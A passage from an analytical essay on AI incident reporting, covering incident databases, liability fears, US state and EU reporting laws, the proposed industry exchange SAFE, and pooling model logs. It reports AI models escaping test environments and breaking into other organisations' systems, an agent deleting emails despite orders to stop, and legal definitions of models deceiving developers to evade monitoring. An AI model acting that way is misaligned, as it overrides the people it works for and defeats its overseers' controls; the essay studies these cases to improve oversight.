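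Anyone can submit a link to a public document. An editor then decides whether it describes what the database's guidelines call "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. A new event gets a number, and the database credits the person who sent the first report. If the event already has a number, the editor attaches the new report to it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, a 2025 paper, proposes using software to suggest which existing event a new report belongs to.

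A database built from news reports needs few contributors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) thanks 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. Like Joseph Henry's weather observers, these submitters are a few enthusiasts from a very large population. They also risk little, because they are usually passing on someone else's account of a failure that wasn't their own.

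*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counted 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1,828, though the number of records may be a little lower. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, reports in his regular *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, or 36 a month (Atherton, 2026). The rate rose to 49 a month from May to July and about 60 a month after that.

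Seeding therefore solved half of the cold start problem, because it made the database worth reading before any company contributed. But anyone can read the database without contributing, so seeding gave companies no new reason to report, as the participation model predicts.

Serving readers also costs money. In November 2025 they downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and hosting costs jumped the next month, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). McGregor responded by offering sponsors early access to the data and a say in how the database develops.

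### A monitor without editors

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and uses software to choose the cases. The monitor listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. The OECD counts an event as an "incident" if it caused harm and as a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the software works. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies the individual articles as a check, writes a summary and looks for duplicates. The OECD says in one place that this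 process finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds around 30.

The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. This works better for a robotaxi crash than for a story that took years to come out, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud.

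Some of the labels are also very loose. In November 2026 the monitor listed as hazards Norwegian limits on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The OECD's software also labelled an anonymous claim about layoffs as an incident while describing it as unverified. The monitor has about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but that difference overstates how much more an engineer could learn from it.

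The OECD also plans to accept reports directly and has designed a schema for them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. They argued that aligning countries' reporting systems later would be costly. In early December 2026, however, the OECD was still developing its system for open submissions. It also has few first-hand reports to standardise, whereas the Brussels conference of 1853 standardised logs that captains already kept. Two of the schema's four sources were the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor, so the fields may partly reflect what journalists write about.

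A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk. It collects no reports of its own. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on severity scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With revised instructions, the best model did at least as well as the human baseline on all five classifications. But the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones.

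The experts may have disagreed partly because the reports were incomplete, and classifying the reports better wouldn't add the missing facts. The tracker also can't confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, because both use the same reports. The OECD's monitor is only a little more independent, because it covers many of the same news stories.

### What the news leaves out

Journalists rarely hear about a near miss unless it happens in public. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and one early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But if a hospital's software suggests ten times the right dose and a nurse notices, probably no one outside the ward will hear about it. Incident databases also contain few failures from inside AI companies. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents happened before deployment,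 although that is when developers test their systems and presumably find many faults. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little.

News stories also seldom explain causes. Paeth and colleagues describe crashes involving the same car models, where the reports lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. One of the database's classification schemes therefore marks each technical cause as known or only potential. Access to a developer's logs would not remove all the uncertainty, because the logs may be incomplete and somebody would still have to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

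Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm. Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the database lists this as one incident, just as it does a catfishing campaign against one Welsh teenager.

A database of news stories also doesn't measure how much AI is used, so it can't show the rate of incidents per use. If incidents double in a year while AI use grows fourfold, that rate halves. The OECD does report incidents as a share of all AI news, and says that this share has fallen. But that could happen simply because newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

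An editor's curiosity can affect the totals too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched back through local press coverage. This preserved cases that the international media had missed, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

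Some of the public documents come from organisations directly involved. Of the five latest reports on the database's home page in mid-November 2026, one came from a news agency and four from organisations' own websites. A Japanese city described how a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall, and the research group Epoch AI reported that a testing firm's AI agents had tried to exploit its website. A New York medical centre told patients about unauthorised use of their data, and Slovenia's medical chamber warned about a fake video of a surgeon. Five reports are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that organisations will describe incidents when they have their own reasons to tell the public.

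### Records that can end up in court

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the lack of company contributors mainly on the fear of lawsuits. Someone suing over a product has to show that it caused harm, and an incident record describes how it did. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial (a process called discovery), so a candid account of what went wrong could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

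The threat of lawsuits has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor also points to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Companies collect complaints, bug reports and examples of bad model behaviour, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but avoid describing them as harms.

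In the participation model, *c* is the burden of sharing a record. If McGregor is right, much of that burden arises earlier, when an employee writes the record. A neutral intermediary could remove the company's name from its copy, as NASA removes pilots' names, but the company would still have the original. American law protects reports that hospitals send to Patient Safety Organizations, and AI companies would need similar protection.

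Fear of lawsuits is probably only part of the explanation. The database had been seeking contributors for years before the verdict against Meta and Google, and McGregor gives no figures on how many companies stayed away for legal reasons. Companies also had little to gain by contributing. AIS, the US government's service for sharing signs of cyberattacks, lost over half its members even though the law protected them. McGregor credits aviation's success to a culture that does not punish people for reporting failures, but the FAA also waives penalties for pilots who report to NASA.

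Governments have been slow to collect the data for a different reason. Records of harm can increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor notes that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to collect and publish data on product hazards was hard-won and is still contested. By contrast, governments have decades of experience with security flaws, and most people accept that publishing these helps companies as well as the public. New reporting laws cover only the most serious AI cases, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would begin with voluntary reporting.

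### Sending incidents through the lawyers

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a distressed user to stop taking medication, the lawyers would study the case and tell the engineers that the product must refer such users to a doctor. The engineers would get a requirement to implement and test, without a file describing the harm. McGregor is working out the details with Arcadia Impact, which also helped launch Inspect Evals.

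This could work because the company benefits from a safer product whether or not anyone else takes part. But the legal protection may be limited. American law generally protects confidential conversations with lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and a court may decide that a routine engineering document isn't legal advice. The engineers could also lose details they need to find the cause.

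Other companies would learn nothing from the case, so they could make the same mistake. McGregor originally built the database to prevent such repetition. Companies could perhaps share the requirements without the incidents that led to them. A rival would then know what to test, but not how often the failure had happened or how badly it had hurt anyone.

### Starting with security

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and expand once they have the staff and systems to handle more. There is some evidence that people will report security problems when they have a reason to. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 1,500 entries for huntr, a site that pays people who find flaws in AI software, and those reports come directly from the finders. But the decline of AIS suggests that a security label won't attract contributors without a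 reward like this.

A security database would also leave out most of the harms that people now record. The table shows how Atherton grouped the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026.

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and official documents | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
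| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Only the 11 incidents (7%) involving agents and cybersecurity fit the proposal easily, and some of those were not attacks. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one caused by an attack on an AI system. A typical voice-cloning scam falls outside that definition because the AI does what its user wants and the victim is a person.

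These figures come from news reports, so they probably understate attacks that companies keep quiet about. That is a reason to collect security data directly rather than rely on the press. But a government that started with security data would still need another way to learn about self-harm, wrongful arrests and fake sexual images. McGregor wants governments to label the data clearly as security data, which should at least stop readers from mistaking it for a record of all AI harm.

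### Why a model flaw is hard to number

Outside researchers could also report flaws in AI models, as they do for other software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which McGregor co-wrote, proposes standard flaw reports and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. AI companies would run programmes to receive reports on a broad range of flaws. Each report would also be shared with every company affected, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. An outsider would write the first record, so the company would not have to volunteer it. But once the company received the report, a court could ask what the company had done about the flaw.

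CVE already covers ordinary software flaws in AI tools, including one in Google's TensorFlow, but it works less well for flaws in how a model behaves. Bieringer and colleagues think simply applying existing reporting methods to attacks on models is "doomed to fail".

One difficulty is deciding what to count. A typical software flaw is an error in particular lines of code, but nearly all models are vulnerable to the same general kinds of attack. If a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards has five phrases, each with 20 interchangeable wordings, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, versions of it. Numbering each version would be impractical, but a single number for all of them would be as little use as the catch-all entry in MITRE's failed list of intrusion events. Bieringer and colleagues propose recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since researchers already know most of the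 general types.

Checking a report is also harder. Companies often keep their models and training data secret, and a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a harmful answer appears in 2% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98^50). Reaching a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 149 attempts. If the company has changed the model since the incident, even that many attempts may not show whether the report was accurate.

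Bieringer and colleagues suggest reproducing the flaw on a public model. If a certain string makes a company's private model repeat its training data, for example, researchers could show the same effect on a public one. Other companies could then test their own models without seeing the private one. But this works only if the researchers have correctly identified the cause.

Software researchers usually give a vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it. An AI developer may have no reliable fix, so waiting doesn't necessarily make publication safe. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful prompts and other attack data and share them in batches. Developers could use each batch to strengthen their next models, and limit access to the current ones in the meantime.

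Responsibility for AI incidents is also harder to assign. CVE lets many vendors assign ID numbers to flaws in their own products, but a medical chatbot may combine one company's model with another's data and a hospital's software. If the chatbot reveals private information, the fault could lie in any of them. Investigators may never find out which, and each organisation can assume the problem is somebody else's.

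Bieringer and colleagues want reports to include the exact model version, its components, its intended use and what access the attacker had. MITRE's early CVE entries held far less. The extra detail would make each AI report more useful but take more work to write. They hope to limit that work by reusing documents that developers already produce and having software process the reports.

They would give the reports to an independent body that could check a flaw without revealing whose model had it. They prefer this to a national agency and point out that MITRE's contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, but they do not say who would pay for the independent body.

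## Can laws or an industry exchange get AI companies to report incidents?

Few AI companies add their own failures to a public database, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require some of them to report failures to a government. In August 2026, a group of technology companies also proposed an exchange where members would report incidents confidentially. Both efforts are at an early stage, and neither has yet produced a public count of reports.

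### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | National authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for major infrastructure disruption | Originally August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
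| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Providers must report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider has to report once a link between the incident and its system is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first. As with the yellow card, providers report a suspicion before anyone has proved the cause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December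 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so this kind of reporting has barely begun.

The EU's other duty covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. A voluntary code of practice, which Zacherl reproduces online, defines "undue delay". Companies that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

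California's law applies to models trained with ten times as much computation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's two reporting deadlines. According to the legal site Counsel Stack, a report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The insurance publisher IRMI shows that New York requires the same four, so a company could send both states the same text. By comparison, the OECD's proposed schema has 29 fields.

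California exempts these reports from its public records law, according to the law firm Sidley. The state will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the state has received any reports. If the first summary lists no incidents, that will be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident is narrow.

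### A break-in that may not count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several conditions:

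- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions during an evaluation of hacking skills, which was apparently not meant to test whether they would attack a real company. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the models tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little.

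A company has to report an incident only if it meets every condition. Suppose the company's lawyers put the chances of meeting the three conditions at 60%, 80% and 30%. If these are independent, the chance that the company has to report is about 14%. A company may also need a long investigation to find out whether its model was being deceptive, although governments want reports partly to prompt investigations.

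Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but in August asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI may have had a selfish reason as well as a public-spirited one. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In the participation model, that scrutiny is part of *c*, the cost of reporting. A law requiring every developer to report would reduce this part of *c*, because a report would no longer single out the company that sent it.

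Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover events that reveal something unexpected, such as a dangerous new ability or a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. They would also let a company send a brief notice while it is still dealing with an incident and give the details later. Whether the July escape is alarming depends partly on how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had and how long OpenAI took to notice. A report with four items would probably include none of these details.

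They also warn that badly designed reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them.

### How large a fine would have to be

In the participation model, a legal duty to report influences companies through the expected fine, which varies greatly between laws. The table assumes that authorities discover one in ten of the incidents that companies hide and then impose the maximum penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the penalties for California and New York. The third row describes a bill in Congress.

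| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty for hiding an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Later violations in New York | $3 million | $300,000 |
| H.R. 9477, for a report 30 days late | $60 million | $6 million |
| EU, for a model provider with annual revenue of €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million |

Suppose that filing a report raises the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one percentage point. That added risk costs the company $500,000 on average, which is more than the expected fine in either state and far less than the expected fine in the EU. Real penalties are usually below the maximum, and a company caught hiding an incident would also suffer bad publicity. Still, California's fine looks small compared with the legal risks that McGregor thinks keep companies silent. The state can seek it only from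 large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

For incidents outside the definition, the state laws leave both *r* and *c* roughly unchanged, whatever the size of the fine.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress has two quite different proposals before it. H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would create a voluntary programme. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House sent it to its science committee. It has not become law. The standards agency NIST would work with CISA on common definitions, reporting formats and a national database, according to the committee's summary (*H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*).

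Common formats would raise *v*, the value of each record to its readers, and a standard form might save contributors some work. But H.R. 9333 would not require companies to submit anything. As with CVE, the main contributors may well be outside researchers who find flaws in other people's models, since they have less to fear from a report than the developer does.

The other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), sponsored by Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to report, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. The events covered include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so the July break-in would fit this bill more easily than the state laws.

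Under H.R. 9477, material that a developer created only to prepare a report could not be used as evidence against that developer in a lawsuit, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. The bill would therefore both add an expected fine and reduce *c*. The protection seems limited, though, because a court could presumably still demand logs and internal messages that existed before the report. Each day of delay would count as a separate offence, and the secretary could issue subpoenas, which would make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered.

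The bill gained its two Democratic cosponsors, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, in late August, a month after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither chamber has held a recorded vote on it. If the bill passed, New York might accept the federal report in place of its own, because the state's new office can approve federal standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### A draft for sharing in confidence

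The voluntary proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for AI security. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. A few weeks before helping to write the rules, Hugging Face was the victim of the kind of event they cover.

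Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would have to report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a company must report even if its AI believed the target was a simulation. This test is much simpler than California's, because a company can usually find out whether its software entered another company's network before it can work out why.

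The process has several deadlines:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible. For customers whose data may have leaked, Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours after a credible exposure.
- It sends SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
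- It reports on its repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would compare the reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend fixes. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems. Publishing these tools would raise *v*, because a small company without security analysts could use a ready-made test much more easily than a description of another company's incident.

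Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, credentials and records of every tool the AI used. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the software around an AI agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. Boitano and the Linux Foundation both cite NASA's reporting system as the model. The comparison is loose, because NASA's system works from pilots' own accounts and excludes accidents, while flight recorders mainly help accident investigators. SAFE would ask members for both the account and the recording. Having both would help an engineer find the cause, but anyone suing the company would also want the recording.

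### Who has joined

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists several developers of large models, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab, but not Meta.

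The absence of the three leading companies matters because some failures appear first in unreleased models, which only their developers can see. Their absence may have little to do with reporting. The alliance campaigns for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and NVIDIA criticises closed AI tools in its announcement for blocking Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. A company that sells access to closed models might support incident reporting but not want to join the alliance. SAFE could avoid this problem by accepting reports from companies outside the alliance.

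The exchange has no reports to share, as of its latest public description. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments and provides no way to file a report.

### What would a company get for reporting?

SAFE has no legal safe harbour, so a company that reports its own failure is not protected from regulators or lawsuits. The alliance expects companies to report anyway, because the security industry is used to sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback".

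That reply is weak evidence. Companies that objected strongly would probably not have joined, and joining requires little of them until they have to report. The habit of sharing also mostly concerns attacks by other people. A security firm that shares the internet address of a criminal's server admits nothing about its own products. Even that kind of sharing fell sharply in AIS, the government's threat-sharing service, although the law protected its members.

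Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who has filed a report with NASA, also objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that no public body has NASA's role. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers", and companies close to the leading AI markets would decide what counts as an incident. Accascina compares this with the management of internet addresses, where private coordination began in 1998 and took until 2016 to win broad international legitimacy. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD help define the categories and spread the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

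The alliance answers that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor would control its findings. The alliance itself moved under the Linux Foundation in September 2026. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expects the move to reassure companies worried about NVIDIA's influence. The foundation neither regulates AI companies nor sells models, so it could serve as a neutral intermediary. But a contributor will care more about who reads the raw reports. If engineers from member companies read them, a company that reports to SAFE will be showing its failure to competitors.

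Accascina also worries that members will keep the lessons to themselves. NASA keeps its reports confidential but publishes a safety bulletin, *CALLBACK*, for everyone. He wants SAFE to publish lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that someone else can review. The draft provides for some publication but allows for legal constraints, which a cautious lawyer could cite to withhold the lessons from most incidents.

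Pilots get penalties waived for reporting, so NASA can give away the lessons without losing its contributors. SAFE offers companies no comparable reward. If it publishes everything, a company can learn just as much without joining. If it restricts the lessons to members, it offers a form of reciprocal access, but developers outside the group don't get the lessons.

### Would anyone notice silence?

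Reciprocal access also works only if the organisers can tell who is contributing. PayNet could audit a lender's files, and the Cyber Threat Alliance could require a set number of points a day. SAFE can't set a quota for incidents, because a careful member may have none. So a company could join, read everyone else's lessons and never report its own incidents.

Suppose each of 120 members has a 5% chance of a reportable incident in any year. An honest member would then have nothing to report in 95% of years, so a year with no reports from one company is almost no evidence that it is hiding incidents. A year with no reports from any member is stronger evidence. The chance of such a year is about 5% if members report half their incidents, and about 74% if they report only one in twenty. After a few years with no reports, the organisers could be fairly sure that members were hiding incidents,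 but they still wouldn't know which ones.

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course whether or not the pilot reports it, which gives the pilot a reason to file a report. An AI oversight body has no comparable way to detect incidents. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, and asks what SAFE can offer instead. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

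Flores is right about incidents that stay inside a company, but SAFE mainly covers incidents with victims outside the company, who can go public themselves. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and announced it five days before OpenAI came forward. A company that expects its victim to go public has less to gain from staying silent. Members of the public can also report incidents through California's portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting* explains, so the state can compare their reports with developers' reports.

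Outside researchers could provide another check. According to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), many of them report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that several share. Researchers can also usually test only models they have access to, so they would be unlikely to discover that an unreleased model had tried to escape and failed.

Companies can also publish incidents on their own terms. In September 2026 OpenAI released a framework for reporting "misalignment", or model behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers want, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Publishing lets OpenAI choose the wording and the date, and it earns the company some credit for openness, which a confidential report to SAFE would not. But each company may define incidents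 differently and leave out the ones it prefers not to discuss, which makes the reports less useful to readers.

### A small club of developers

The leading developers already have a private channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. The forum includes the companies missing from SAFE, and Microsoft and Amazon belong to both.

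In the participation model with *c* = 10 and *r* = 2, each member of a six-developer club will take part as long as the other five do, if one developer's information is worth more than (10 − 2) / 5 = 1.6 to another. At *v* = 0.5, a firm would need 16 other contributors to break even. A value above 1.6 is plausible for the club because its members build similar systems and probably share many weaknesses, whereas most of SAFE's 120 members would find the information less useful.

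The forum also keeps *c* low, since a company can judge five known rivals more easily than a large and changing membership. But hospitals, banks and governments that use these models learn nothing directly from it. The public also can't check how often members share, so the agreement's existence is not evidence that it works. The agreement focuses on threats and weaknesses, which a developer can describe without admitting that its own model has harmed somebody.

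### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended combining compulsory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for incidents the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public and journalists. The paper, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed that one authority set minimum requirements for all three and that an independent agency investigate the most important cases. It drew partly on healthcare, where voluntary systems had missed incidents and produced records that were hard to compare.

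The AI Incident Database was already collecting reports from the public when the state laws made some reports compulsory and the SAFE draft proposed a voluntary route. The United States has no common minimum format for the three, so an analyst might have trouble telling when reports in each describe the same incident. Administrators had similar trouble with software flaws before CVE.

In a hybrid system, the harder question is which incidents companies must report and which they may report voluntarily. Requiring reports of serious harm while keeping near-miss reports voluntary limits the legal burden, but it exempts the incidents that companies can most easily keep quiet. A government would hear about 50 deaths without a report from the developer, but it is much less likely to hear about a model that nearly escaped from a test. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control over a model and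 theft of a model reportable even if they harm nobody.

Aviation also combines the two, since airlines must report accidents and pilots may report lesser events to NASA. SB 53 also penalises large AI developers that break their own published safety rules. California could offer them something like the pilots' waiver by dropping that penalty when they promptly report a near miss caused by an inadvertent breach. If a violation had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the waiver would be worth at most $100,000 per violation, so it would have little effect without larger fines or better detection. Lawmakers might find the waiver easier to defend if it excluded accidents, as the pilots' waiver does.

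## Can records of how deployed models behave be pooled?

An incident report exists only if somebody notices a problem. Software logs every session, whether or not anything goes wrong, much as the Mannheim observers recorded calm days as well as storms. AI companies already have enormous numbers of these logs. The cold start problem here is getting companies to share them and getting anyone to read them.

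### What a log contains

The log of a simple chatbot exchange typically holds the question, the answer, the time and the name of the model. An agent, a model that can act through other software, leaves a longer record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format that covers details of the session, the messages, the agent's use of tools, its written reasoning and events in the surrounding system. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the messages show which day the customer asked for, the tool records show which day the agent sent to the airline, and the reasoning may show why they differ.

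Often no single company holds all of this. If an airline builds its booking assistant on another company's model, the model's developer handles the text going in and out and may also have the model's reasoning. The airline's own computers record what happened to the booking.

How long a company keeps a log depends on its contracts and its users' settings. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) mentions organisations that have "Zero Retention" agreements with Anthropic. The SAFE draft would make companies preserve evidence after an incident, but they can't preserve a log that they deleted before anyone discovered the incident.

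### Months without a reader

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. The logs of these incidents came from tests rather than customers, but they show how long a record can exist before anyone understands it. The dates come from three company statements: OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

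| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First sign or incident | Late May, when one team saw early signs | April, when the earliest incident took place |
| Company finds the break-in | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July, the day after a review of transcripts began |
| Affected organisations | Hugging Face had detected it and gone public on 16 July | Anthropic notified them on 27 July |
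| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies disclosed what had happened within a week of finding out. Finding out took longer, about eight weeks for OpenAI and three months for Anthropic. OpenAI says that the leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not realise the significance of what the other team had seen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

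Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without the logs, perhaps nobody would have known. That weakens the hope that victims will expose incidents, as Hugging Face did, when developers keep quiet about them.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, a competitor, to begin its review two days later. Anthropic found three incidents of its own, even though the companies exchanged no logs. This is a single case, but it suggests that *v*, the value of one contributor's data to another, can be high among companies that build similar systems.

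### Conversations that users give away

Researchers can also get logs from users, without waiting for a company to release them. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers started collecting conversations because AI companies published so little about how people use chatbots. One early collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023), holds a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from a website where visitors could try the models for free.

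*WildChat* (2024) describes a similar exchange. Its researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Users didn't need an account, but they had to consent twice, the second time to a warning that their data "may be published or shared". Each record includes the time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of their internet address, which helps researchers link conversations that probably came from the same person.

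WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversations. In the participation model, that access is a private return, and the first donor got as much of it as later donors did, so WildChat had no tipping point to reach. But somebody had to pay for the chatbot, and the offer has probably lost much of its appeal now that companies give away better models themselves.

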